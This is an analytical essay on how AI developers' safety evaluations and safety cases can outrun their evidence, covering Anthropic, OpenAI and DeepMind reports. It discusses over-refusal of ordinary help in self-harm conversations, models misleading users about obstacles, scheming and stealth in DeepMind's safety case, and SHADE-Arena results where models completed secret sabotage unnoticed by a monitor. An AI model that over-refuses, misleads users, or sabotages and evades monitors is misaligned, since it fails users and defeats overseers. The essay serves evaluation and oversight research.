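METR wrote two versions of its review. The original, which METR recommends to readers, covers the report as it stood in April. The updated version assumes that Anthropic will disclose the missing answer and restore the word "modest". Neither correction would affect the 50% option or the reasoning from AI research to catastrophe, and METR finds the evidence inadequate in both versions. No corrected edition of the February report seems to have been published, so it is unclear whether Anthropic made the changes.

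Anthropic published a new report in August, for which it had updated the threshold for automated AI research. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, had the power to request an outside review of that report but had not done so, according to Zvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Whether a test measures what the claim is about

A larger survey would have reduced the element of chance in the answers, but it would still have measured what employees expected about a junior colleague's job, and the claim was about catastrophe. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the property that the claim is about. The term comes from psychology, where nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so researchers have to argue that a questionnaire measures them.

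Anthropic addressed this problem in *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), its advice to people who build safety tests. The company writes that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" and acknowledges that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on tests somebody built.

Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports an example about refusals from Anthropic's advice. Developers often measure safety by how often a model refuses harmful requests. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score, yet it would leave a person in crisis without support or directions to human help. Suppose a test contains 100 such conversations, and the user asks for a method in ten of them. A model that refuses all 100 has a refusal rate of 100%. A model that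 withholds the method in those ten and responds with care in the other ninety has a refusal rate of 10%, but is plainly better. Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

A test can also measure the right behaviour but stop at a single answer when it should cover a whole conversation. People draw harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually, so a good first answer may be weak evidence about the fifth. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's example of a user who presents a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative looking for a financially secure partner. The questions look harmful only when read together. Anthropic therefore fails the model if it responds inappropriately at any point in a simulated conversation. Testing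 whole conversations matters even without a clever attacker. If a model handled each message properly 98% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get through five messages without a mistake only about 90% of the time.

A score also depends on the grader. Developers often use one AI model to grade another's answers, and Anthropic cautions that the grader may pass an answer because it contains a warning, even though harmful information follows. The score then measures whether answers contain warnings. Anthropic recommends checking automated graders against human experts.

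In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic asks researchers who study users' wellbeing to state exactly what they are measuring and what counts as a pass. The test conditions should also match the setting that the claim is about. For instance, researchers shouldn't test a claim about a consumer chatbot through the interface for programmers, because the two can behave differently. Anthropic also lists saturation as a fault, because a test can't distinguish between the leading models once they all get nearly everything right.

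OpenAI has the same difficulty measuring alignment, which is roughly whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It can't test a model in every situation, so it relies on proxies, and it treats how well they carry over to unfamiliar situations as a central research question. Its system cards for GPT-6.2 report on several distinct kinds of failure, such as getting around restrictions, misleading users about obstacles, and carrying out unauthorised requests from other AI agents. Readers can then check a claim about one kind of failure against the result for that kind, which is harder with a single score for "alignment".

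Anthropic's November advice is about how models behave and excludes tests of specific capabilities, so it doesn't strictly apply to the staff survey, but the underlying question does. METR's recommendations for future reports include tracking the efficiency of AI algorithms over time and how much developers spend on the various inputs to AI research. Both measures are closer to the speed of research, which is how the danger would arise, than opinions about a junior post are, though neither measures catastrophe.

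### The same gaps in 2025

Zach Stein-Perlman had already raised such problems in June 2025, in a post on his blog, ailabwatch, titled *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He examined the safety evaluations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint was that the companies published results and conclusions without explaining how the results supported the conclusions, or what result would have changed the companies' minds. The models he discussed are now old, so the analysis is best read as history.

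OpenAI's model o3 matched or substantially beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI said the test was reaching saturation. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, but did not explain why these results put o3 below that threshold. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in this area. It published results from six multiple-choice tests but no human scores for comparison. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which it was guarding more strictly, but Stein-Perlman noted that a model weaker than a dangerous one can still be dangerous.

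The reports on hacking had similar gaps. OpenAI said that its models did not succeed "sufficiently" at professional-level exercises, which require breaking into a system to find a hidden string of text. Its Deep Research product had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI had not said how many would be sufficient. DeepMind did not state its thresholds for hacking either, though Stein-Perlman accepted that its models' scores were low enough to suggest they were safe in this respect.

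Publishing a threshold doesn't fully solve the problem. Anthropic's February 2026 report gives one for a trial in which people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The threshold was a score 2.8 times that of people with only the internet. People using Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high as the internet-only group, and people using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high. Both results were below the threshold, yet Anthropic had put the stricter safeguards on Opus 4. That was the cautious choice, but it means readers can't tell from the threshold which result would have decided whether to apply those safeguards.

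Stein-Perlman's other complaint was that the companies' elicitation was often weak. These were his examples:

| Test | Lower result | Higher result | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, with Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR) | the tester |
| DeepMind's one AI research test | about 0.15 | about 0.72 | several attempts instead of one |
| One group of hacking tests on a Meta model | 5% | 100% | other researchers' better elicitation |

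Anthropic's newer Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 on the same part of RE-Bench, an apparent gain of 0.03 over the old model. The gap between Anthropic's and METR's results for the old model was 0.30. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so differences in effort may not explain the whole gap. Stein-Perlman called his own examples cherry-picked, so they show that weak elicitation happened and how large its effect could be, but not how common it was.

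The number of attempts matters because users can often try again and keep the best result. If a model solves a task one time in ten, a test with a single attempt will usually end in failure. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Anthropic once planned to give models ten attempts and count one success as a pass, reasoning that somebody could probably raise a 10% success rate much higher without much trouble.

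The Meta case resembles the Opus 4.6 case. According to Stein-Perlman, Meta correctly concluded that the model did not have dangerous hacking abilities. But Meta based this conclusion on tests that missed most of what the model could do, and a more dangerous model might also have passed them.

Anthropic also reused a test it had already discounted. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, it described its version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, as saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. When it released the Claude 4 models, it reported that they scored below the threshold on this test but did not repeat the warning. The low scores may well have been accurate, but by Anthropic's own earlier assessment, they could not show that the models were safe.

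### What later reports changed

By February 2026 Anthropic was more open about this. It conceded in the Opus 4.6 system card that saturated tests were no longer useful for ruling out danger, and in the Risk Report it published the score that had passed its own rule-out threshold. This was an improvement on the treatment of LAB-Bench, but it also left the conclusion depending mostly on the staff survey.

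The claim about AI research had changed by November. With Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it believed that using the model internally did not double the speed of its overall AI research. This claim addresses acceleration, which METR had found missing from the February argument, and it includes a number, so evidence can contradict it. The blogger Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argues that the evidence nearly did. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When METR refitted its statistical model 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher.

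Based on those figures, Anthropic's belief was more likely right than wrong, but Anthropic could not be confident in it. Zvi's argument also has a gap, because METR's estimate was for a different internal model, which he describes as reasonably close in capability to Mythos 5.2. He still could not tell which results in biology or hacking would have changed Anthropic's mind. Stein-Perlman had made a similar complaint seventeen months earlier.

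Zvi reports that the day after the release, Anthropic updated its stock-market filing to say that it had met its threshold for AI research after all. The threshold applies when the company observes or expects a given degree of acceleration, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models. Strictly speaking, the two statements are compatible, since the system card describes the current effect of Mythos 5.2 and the filing describes where the company's research is heading. Someone who read only the system card could easily have missed the difference.

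## Safety cases whose key terms are left undefined

A safety claim can outgrow its evidence without being reworded if one of its terms is undefined. Suppose a developer writes that a model "could not cause severe harm" but never says how much harm is severe. One reader may think of human extinction, while another includes a billion-dollar computer outage. Evidence that the model couldn't end humanity may not help show that it couldn't cause such an outage. Comparing earlier and later versions of the claim won't reveal this problem, because the wording hasn't changed.

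Google DeepMind used this phrase in a 2025 safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. In April 2026, outside reviewers published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which describes in detail what the case leaves undefined.

### DeepMind's argument

DeepMind's top claim is a template stating that model X in deployment Y "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if its aims conflicted with its developers' intentions. The argument starts from the premise that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and at least basic situational awareness, which is roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and how people are running and watching it. DeepMind then argues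 that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities and so could not cause severe harm.

The logic is sound enough in outline. If a vault opens only with both a key and a code, someone who lacks either one can't open it. The argument also means DeepMind doesn't have to prove that the model's aims are good, which would be much harder.

DeepMind argues that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under comparable oversight would need to be as stealthy as those employees. It cites expert opinion to support its claim that a model would also need situational awareness. To show that Gemini lacks these abilities, it uses tests that stand in for real scheming. Gemini did worse than humans on tasks requiring stealth and did not reliably pass tasks meant to reveal situational awareness.

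The argument requires the model to lack only one of the two abilities, so DeepMind could complete it with good evidence about either. The reviewers recommend showing that the model lacks both. A model with little situational awareness of its own might get what it lacks from the deployment, for instance by reading about the company's monitoring in its prompt or finding a password that someone had left exposed.

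### What the key terms could mean

Six people each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the case, or roughly four person-months. They first read it separately to avoid groupthink. They then checked its logic and sources, identified ways an internally deployed model could cause severe harm, and built arguments against the case. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter a developer's tendency to confirm its own view. Robin Bloomfield, who helped write the review, also co-developed the method it used, Assurance 2.0, so some of the criticism concerns that method's conventions, but the missing definitions would be a problem under any convention.

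The safety case does not define "severe harm". In another 2025 paper, DeepMind described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide the exact threshold. The reviewers could not assess the claim without a threshold, so they defined severe harm as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

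"Internal deployment" is just as vague. It could mean use within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android, Chrome and Gmail. A mistake in an Android update can do far more damage than a mistake in a research project. DeepMind did not specify which teams would use the model, what they would use it for, or who would oversee it.

The reviewers also couldn't tell what "AI model" referred to. Their own diagram of a realistic deployment had eleven parts, including the language model, its memory, its tools, its permissions, the monitoring software and the people who approve its work. DeepMind had mainly tested the language model. Anyone who takes "AI model" to mean the whole deployment will assume that the tests covered much more than they did.

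Even the cause of the harm is unclear. DeepMind mostly discusses severe harm through scheming, but its top claim doesn't mention scheming and so appears to cover accidents too. After DeepMind clarified the claim, the reviewers understood that the broad wording was intentional. DeepMind had assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. On that reading, the claim depends heavily on how good the oversight is.

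### The support for each premise

The table sets out the main premises and the reviewers' assessment of them.

| Premise | DeepMind's support | The reviewers' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| People under default oversight cannot cause severe harm | "threat modelling and examples" | an analogy in a short paragraph, without worked examples or data |
| Severe harm requires basic situational awareness | expert consensus | the cited literature supports a weaker premise |
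| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth | stand-in tasks | moderate support for poor stealth on those tasks, weak support for inability in deployment |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks basic situational awareness | stand-in tasks | moderate support for failure on those tasks, weak support for inability in deployment |

The weaker premise is that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. One report DeepMind cites, by Ajeya Cotra, supports the claim that deliberate scheming needs some situational awareness, but it doesn't set a minimum. Another, by Richard Ngo and colleagues, also describes failures that need none, such as a model that has learned the wrong goal. Neither establishes that severe harm becomes possible at "basic" awareness. Because DeepMind did not define "basic" precisely, other researchers can't easily check which models fall below it.

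DeepMind ran eleven tests of situational awareness, but nine were variations on one task, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. Failing them is good evidence that the model doesn't reliably do what those tasks require, but much weaker evidence about a model that has been running for weeks with a memory and access to company documents.

One of DeepMind's own results is evidence against its premise about oversight. According to the reviewers, current models swayed people's decisions without being detected in 35% to 56% of attempts.

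### Whether two accidents refute the premise

The reviewers also use two accidents to challenge the premise about oversight. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Both changes got past the company's ordinary controls without exceptional stealth.

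Only CrowdStrike clearly meets the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, since Knight Capital's reported loss was less than half their $1 billion threshold. Even CrowdStrike might not count as significantly harming humanity, which is how DeepMind describes the harm. DeepMind doesn't define that phrase, so whether the reviewers have found a counterexample depends on how it is interpreted.

If severe harm begins at $1 billion, the CrowdStrike outage refutes DeepMind's premise that people under default oversight "cannot" cause severe harm. DeepMind could narrow the premise to people who intend to cause harm. Nobody at CrowdStrike meant to crash millions of computers, so the outage doesn't show that a saboteur would have escaped notice.

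The accidents still weaken this narrower premise. They show that a single change can pass ordinary checks and do enormous damage. A saboteur could submit such a change and, if caught, call it a mistake, which probably takes less stealth than the most skilled humans have. But a saboteur would have to know which change to make, and companies release a great many updates that cause no disaster, so two accidents are weak evidence of how often a deliberate attempt would succeed.

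An example from the reviewers' appendix may be more relevant. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost several billion euros on unauthorised bets that one of its traders had hidden. He was trying to make money rather than do harm, but he deceived the people overseeing him. Whether his case contradicts DeepMind's premise depends on whether he was among the most skilled humans at concealment, and DeepMind did not define that level either.

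If DeepMind narrowed the premise, it would also have to narrow its conclusion to "could not cause severe harm by scheming". That conclusion would not cover one of the reviewers' scenarios, in which an AI coding assistant changes the settings of a cloud service and a human approves the change without noticing the danger. The service later fails under normal load, taking down payment processors, airlines and hospitals. The assistant needs no stealth, situational awareness or hidden aim to cause this harm.

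### Research paper or deployment decision

How harshly to judge the case depends partly on its purpose, which the reviewers couldn't establish. DeepMind cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests it may have played some part in the decision to deploy the model. But in a later version of its safety framework, DeepMind called its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision, objecting, for example, that DeepMind had not published a log of hazards or a target for the remaining risk. Readers would not normally expect either in a research paper, but clear definitions matter there too.

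The reviewers praised the case's clear structure and thoughtful tests, commended DeepMind for making the tests public, and found the case unusually open about its dependence on them. They consider its gaps typical of the field. DeepMind had already raised ten of the reviewers' twenty specific objections (or "defeaters"), including that an AI might act too fast for its overseers and that a company might weaken oversight to save money. For these ten, the reviewers criticized DeepMind for still expecting its case to hold in the near future without estimating the risks or explaining why they were acceptable.

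DeepMind had the opportunity to comment on a draft of the review. It does not seem to have published a reply.

### Fallacies in older safety cases

Undefined terms are an old problem in safety cases. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues listed 33 kinds of faulty reasoning for engineers to look for. They drew on five general lists of fallacies and on their own reading of real safety cases. They left out fallacies that involve wilful deception because they assumed that safety arguments contain none.

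Five of the 33 concern language, including vagueness, ambiguity and equivocation. A vague term, such as "severe harm", has no clear boundary. An ambiguous term, such as "internal deployment", has more than one possible meaning. Equivocation occurs when a term changes meaning partway through an argument. DeepMind's argument risks this if "AI model" means the language model in the account of the tests and the whole deployed system in the conclusion. The argument would then look valid, but its conclusion would not follow.

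Two of the authors independently read three safety cases and then agreed on a combined list of fallacies.

| Subject of the safety case | Pages reviewed | Fallacies | Fallacies of language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe | 9 | 29 | 4 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 | 2 | 0 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 2 | 14 | 6 |

Together, the three cases contained 45 fallacies, ten of them in the use of language. The top goal of the airspace case was "the airspace is safe", which is as vague as DeepMind's "severe harm". The counts need some care, because 15 of the 29 fallacies in the aircraft case were the same faulty inference repeated, the two air-traffic cases were preliminary, and the reviewers read only the parts set out as diagrams. Three cases, chosen because non-specialists could follow them, are too few and too selective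 a sample to estimate how common such fallacies are.

The waste case contained few fallacies, though it was long and had to support a claim about the next ten million years. One reader initially objected that it treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, but both readers later agreed that the reasoning was valid. Greenwell and colleagues accept such arguments when someone has searched thoroughly enough for contrary evidence.

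Readers may also disagree about which words are unclear. In the aircraft case, each reader flagged two ambiguities, and none of them matched. They agreed more on the airspace case, where one reader found six language problems and the other found two of those six. An author who asks only one colleague to look for unclear terms may therefore miss some that another would notice. But adding readers costs money. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) describes such reviews as manual work that requires expensive expertise.

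### What counts as a safety case

Some safety engineers think that AI researchers have also stretched the term "safety case". In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare safety cases for frontier AI with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Engineers in those industries maintain a safety case from the start of a system's development until its retirement. It covers the hazards they identified, what they did about them, and the risk that remains. AI researchers have mostly written about whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues object that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that a lack of crashes during testing would not be enough.

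AI researchers often justify safety cases by pointing to their use in older industries. A reader who knows safety cases from nuclear power may therefore expect an AI safety case to contain years of evidence about the model's design, when it contains only tests of the finished model. Feakins and colleagues argue that if researchers adopt the name without the methods, the industrial record no longer gives them a reason to use safety cases, and they should describe what they are doing differently.

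Reviewers also find basic faults in how safety cases are constructed. One published template for hacking risks links evidence directly to the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", without an argument explaining why the evidence supports that claim. The reviewers of DeepMind's case found the same kind of gap between its test results and its claims.

The AI researchers have a partial defence, since a document with a stated, narrow purpose need not mislead anyone. Clymer and colleagues explicitly limit their framework, which many later authors build on, to deployment decisions and say that it could be adapted to decisions about training. Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the rest of a system's life. Feakins and colleagues answer that development and release are too closely connected to assess separately, because many of the choices that make a model dangerous or safe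 are made before there is a finished model to test.

The two groups also differ over evidence about how a company works, such as its safety culture. Hilton and colleagues wrote a list of open problems for AI safety cases, and Feakins and colleagues read it as implying that such evidence is useful only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest instead that more capable systems depend more on the organisation running them. Both views could be partly right, because a good safety culture can't show that a powerful model is harmless, but there is reason to doubt a company's tests if its safety culture is poor.

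Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with an example but do not test whether it prevents more harm. The example's top goal is "Frontier AI System does not lead to catastrophic impact", and "catastrophic impact" needs as careful a definition as "severe harm". They recognise this difficulty. They ask whether a developer giving a model a badly specified goal becomes a hazardous event only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage or a certain number of deaths, and who decides this.

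### The widening meaning of "safety"

A developer can define every technical term in a safety case and still mislead readers with the word "safe". Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that its meaning has broadened. They start from a common definition in safety engineering, that a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. People discussing AI now also use "safety" to mean protection from other kinds of harm, such as discrimination, damage to democracy and the loss of human control over AI, and from milder harms, such as anxiety or emotional dependence on a chatbot.

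Concept creep is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual broadening of words related to harm. "Bullying", for example, once referred to repeated, intentional aggression by children against weaker children. It now also covers the behaviour of adults at work, and acts that are neither repeated nor intentional.

Fearnley and Habli support their argument with selected papers, laws and policy documents. They do not count how often people used "safety" in each sense over time, and they acknowledge that they are partly comparing two fields, safety engineering and AI. Their evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that people now use the word in several senses than for any claim about when or how fast its meaning changed. Using the word in several senses is enough to cause misunderstanding. For example, a developer may call a chatbot safe because it won't help with weapons, while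 a parent takes the word to cover a lonely teenager's mood.

Fearnley and Habli take no position on whether the broader meaning is better overall, but they consider conflict among researchers one of its drawbacks. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's Institute for Ethics and AI, complained that the summit's declaration had stretched safety to include "Pretty much all values under the sun".

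They also expect safety cases to benefit, because authors who can't rely on a shared meaning of "safe" will have to write down which harms they considered, why those harms matter for the system, and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. An author can do this without settling what safety ought to mean. DeepMind, for instance, could have chosen a figure for severe harm, as its reviewers did. Readers who preferred a lower figure could then have seen that the case did not cover it.

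## Old evidence applied to new models and new uses

Even when a developer defines every term in a safety claim, the evidence may be about a different system, because the system changes after the tests. Repeating every test on every version takes a lot of time and work. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), Anthropic's first report on whether one of its models might commit sabotage took six months and needed information from hundreds of people. Anthropic released three newer models before the report was finished.

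So developers carry old results over to new versions, and they are often right to. A new logo on version 4 of the imagined assistant is no reason to repeat the March test. The full argument is that version 3 has the property, version 4 differs from it in certain ways, and those differences don't affect the property. The last premise needs its own evidence and is the easiest to leave out.

Each time a developer applies old evidence to a new version of a model, the evidence supports less confidence. Suppose a developer is 95% confident in a claim about version 3, and 90% confident that each new set of changes makes no difference to it. If these doubts are independent, the argument supports about 86% confidence for version 4 and 62% for version 7. The claim may still be true of version 7, but the developer would have to test that version to restore the confidence.

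### "Less capable, so it inherits the claim"

Testers can sometimes support a claim that a new model lacks an ability by showing that it is weaker than a model they have already cleared. If skilled testers could not get the old model to plan a cyberattack, and the new one is worse at everything such an attack requires, the new one can't plan it either. This comparison works only if both models have the same tools and testers put equal effort into each. The new model also has to be weaker in the abilities that matter for the attack, since models can improve in one respect and get worse in another.

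Anthropic found this with SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to finish an ordinary task and a secret harmful one while a second model watches for anything suspicious. In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) gives the share of attempts in which the model completed the harmful task without arousing much suspicion:

| Setting | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 (newer) |
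|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning on, and visible to the monitor | 11% | 0% |
| Extended reasoning off, with a hidden scratchpad | 16% | 26% |
| Neither | 11% | 17% |

Opus 4 was better than Sonnet 3.7 at the sabotage itself, but when it reasoned at length it kept mentioning the secret task, even after clear instructions not to. A developer who ran only the first setting could have concluded that Opus 4 was the weaker saboteur and applied to it any safety claim made for Sonnet 3.7, even though the other two settings suggest that Opus 4 was the stronger one.

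OpenAI made a comparison of this kind in 2025, when it published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1. Fortune reported OpenAI's explanation that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since o3 and o4-mini scored higher on many benchmarks. But OpenAI was also promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found some risks below the company's threshold. OpenAI therefore couldn't apply GPT-4o's result to GPT-4.1 on the grounds that GPT-4.1 was weaker. It might have applied a claim about what o3 was unable to do, but only if GPT-4.1 was weaker than o3 at the dangerous tasks in particular.

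Claims about behaviour don't transfer this way. A weaker model can be more willing to help with a harmful request, or worse at noticing that a request is harmful. Claims about safeguards don't transfer this way either. A filter trained to recognise dangerous answers as version 3 phrases them may miss the same content from version 4, even if version 4 is less capable. The developer has to compare behaviour and safeguards directly.

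### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the 737 MAX show how much can depend on a change made after the first assessment. The aircraft had a new flight-control function called MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS could move the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots.

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the condition "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft records that Boeing repeatedly cited this result in internal documents but never gave it to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to certify the aircraft. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* explains that a failure that takes pilots that long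 to counter is classed as catastrophic and requires specific design safeguards. Boeing eventually decided that pilots would react within four seconds, which helped put the failure in the less severe "major" category.

On the morning of 30 March 2016, two leaders of the 737 MAX programme approved a redesign that let MCAS activate at lower speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to take MCAS out of the flight manual and the training material. The official, who didn't know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it when he asked.

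Boeing did not re-run its safety assessments on the updated logic, according to Aviation Week. The category "major" was therefore still applied to a function that now had about four times the authority and could activate at speeds where the earlier version would not have. In October 2018, faulty sensor data triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight before the plane crashed, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019 killed another 157.

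Outdated evidence was only part of the problem. The simulator result was a warning about the original design too, and keeping it from the FAA was a separate failure, though no specific rule required Boeing to share it. Boeing's engineers also had chances to catch the problem after the redesign. In June 2016, one of them asked whether repeated activations were a safety issue. A colleague doubted it, but added that a pilot could try to counter MCAS and end up with the aircraft badly out of trim, as later happened on both flights.

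Boeing had also argued from similarity. In 2013 its staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function, because presenting it as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". One of the programme's main goals was to let pilots of the previous 737 switch to the MAX without simulator training. The House Transportation Committee accepts that the description was technically accurate and that Boeing told the FAA about MCAS, sometimes calling it new. But MCAS moved the stabilizer faster than Speed Trim did, and Lion Air crash investigators thought a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake it for Speed Trim. The committee found it hard to tell whether Boeing meant to deceive anyone or showed poor judgement.

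### Medical devices approved by comparison

US law allows many medical devices to be cleared for sale mainly because they are similar to an existing device. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can get a device cleared by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

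A clearance therefore supports a comparison with the predicate, and is only as good as that predicate. Many early predicates were devices already on sale in May 1976, when Congress introduced the system, and the FDA had never assessed most of them individually. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court described the process as "focused on equivalence, not safety".

A newly cleared device can itself become a predicate, so small differences can add up. If each device may be 2% worse than its predicate, then after ten steps the latest device can be about 20% worse than the first, even though every comparison was fair. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced one such chain back from a hip implant that DePuy recalled in 2010 and found 95 devices spread over more than five decades.

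AI-enabled devices also descend from chains of earlier devices. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) studied those that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021, in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks*. More than a third originated from devices without AI. In radiology especially, the AI's task often changed along the chain, so a program that detects one condition might descend from one that did something else with the same kind of scan. Only a few recalls seemed to involve the AI itself, which is mildly reassuring. But recalls are a crude measure of harm, because a hospital may never find out that its software contributed to a missed diagnosis.

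The FDA has a reasonable case for keeping the route. Most new devices are modest changes to familiar ones, and a new clinical trial for each would delay improvements and add little to what doctors know. Reviewers can demand performance data, including clinical data, where a difference matters, and the riskiest devices generally have to go through a stricter process. In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine recommended replacing the route because it could not reliably establish safety and effectiveness, but stressed that it was not calling the devices already on sale unsafe. The FDA kept the route, and in draft guidance from 2023 it advised manufacturers to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or a design-related recall. This helps with bad predicates, but small changes can still add up over a long chain of sound ones, so that the newest device differs greatly from the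 first.

### Models built between test rounds

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) defines critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm if nobody adds safeguards. Google sets an alert threshold well below each level. If a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level, so the rule doesn't require a comparison with each new version.

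Suppose the critical level is a score of 80 and the alert threshold is 60 (both numbers are invented). The rule would fail only if a model just under 60 gained more than 20 points before the next round of testing. It is therefore sound if progress between rounds is always smaller than the gap. Google also tests when it sees an exceptional jump in capability, but it could miss an ability that jumps without a matching jump in the general scores people watch. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* adds that developers deliberately improve some of the relevant abilities, such as situational awareness, because those abilities make products more useful.

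Google applied the rule to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level. The March 2025 version of 2.5 Pro reached none when Google tested it, but it did reach one alert threshold, for help with cyberattacks. The rule no longer covered that risk, so Google repeated some of its hacking tests on the May version. The May version solved 22 of the 48 challenges on the main benchmark, compared with 21 for the March version.

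For the other three areas, which included weapons and deception, Google relied on the March results. In the text it wrote that the May version was "unlikely" to reach those critical levels, which fairly presents the claim as an inference. In the summary table, the results column for the May version reads "N/A" in all three areas, but a single column covering both versions reads "CCL not reached". A reader who reads only that column will mistake the inference about the May version for a test result.

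The two versions also differed enough that "about the same model" describes them only loosely. Between the March and May versions, the score on a coding benchmark rose from 70.4% to 75.6%, while the score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 86.7% to 83.0%. Google compared safety violations in both versions with those in an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. The May version improved on that model by more than the March version did for text and images, and by slightly less across languages, though the language difference was small enough to be noise. The model card is evidence of Google's practice in spring 2025, before the company revised its safety framework that September, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

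### Anthropic's conditions for later models

In its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tried to write the missing premise down. The report concludes that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage is very low but not negligible. A closing section, on the "scope of applicability", lists what the conclusion relies on and gives examples of events that would put it in doubt for a later model. These are some of them:

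| What the conclusion relies on | What would put it in doubt |
|---|---|
| Every widely used new model has had an alignment audit | Broad use of a newly fine-tuned model without one |
| The audit still works at the new model's level of ability | A gain in reasoning worth at least three months of early-2025 progress |
| Tests can detect skill at sabotage | A new method that cuts a model's failure rate on one of them to under half of Opus 4's |
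| Progress is gradual | Five times as much reinforcement learning as the last covered model had |
| People can see what the model does | A risky deployment that fewer than 25 technical staff can meaningfully observe |
| No major government relies heavily on Claude | A credible report that one uses such a system for high-stakes decisions |

The last two conditions concern how people use a model, so a model can fall outside the report's scope even if it hasn't changed. For example, the evidence about monitoring came from Anthropic's offices, so it wouldn't cover the use of Opus 4 in a ministry.

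The first condition is strict because much of the evidence concerns alignment, which Anthropic considers very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model behaves. Anthropic expects nearly every new model to need at least a partial repeat of the audit. It exempts only small "patches" that use less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute and that it doesn't expect to change the model's alignment, though that expectation is itself a small inherited claim.

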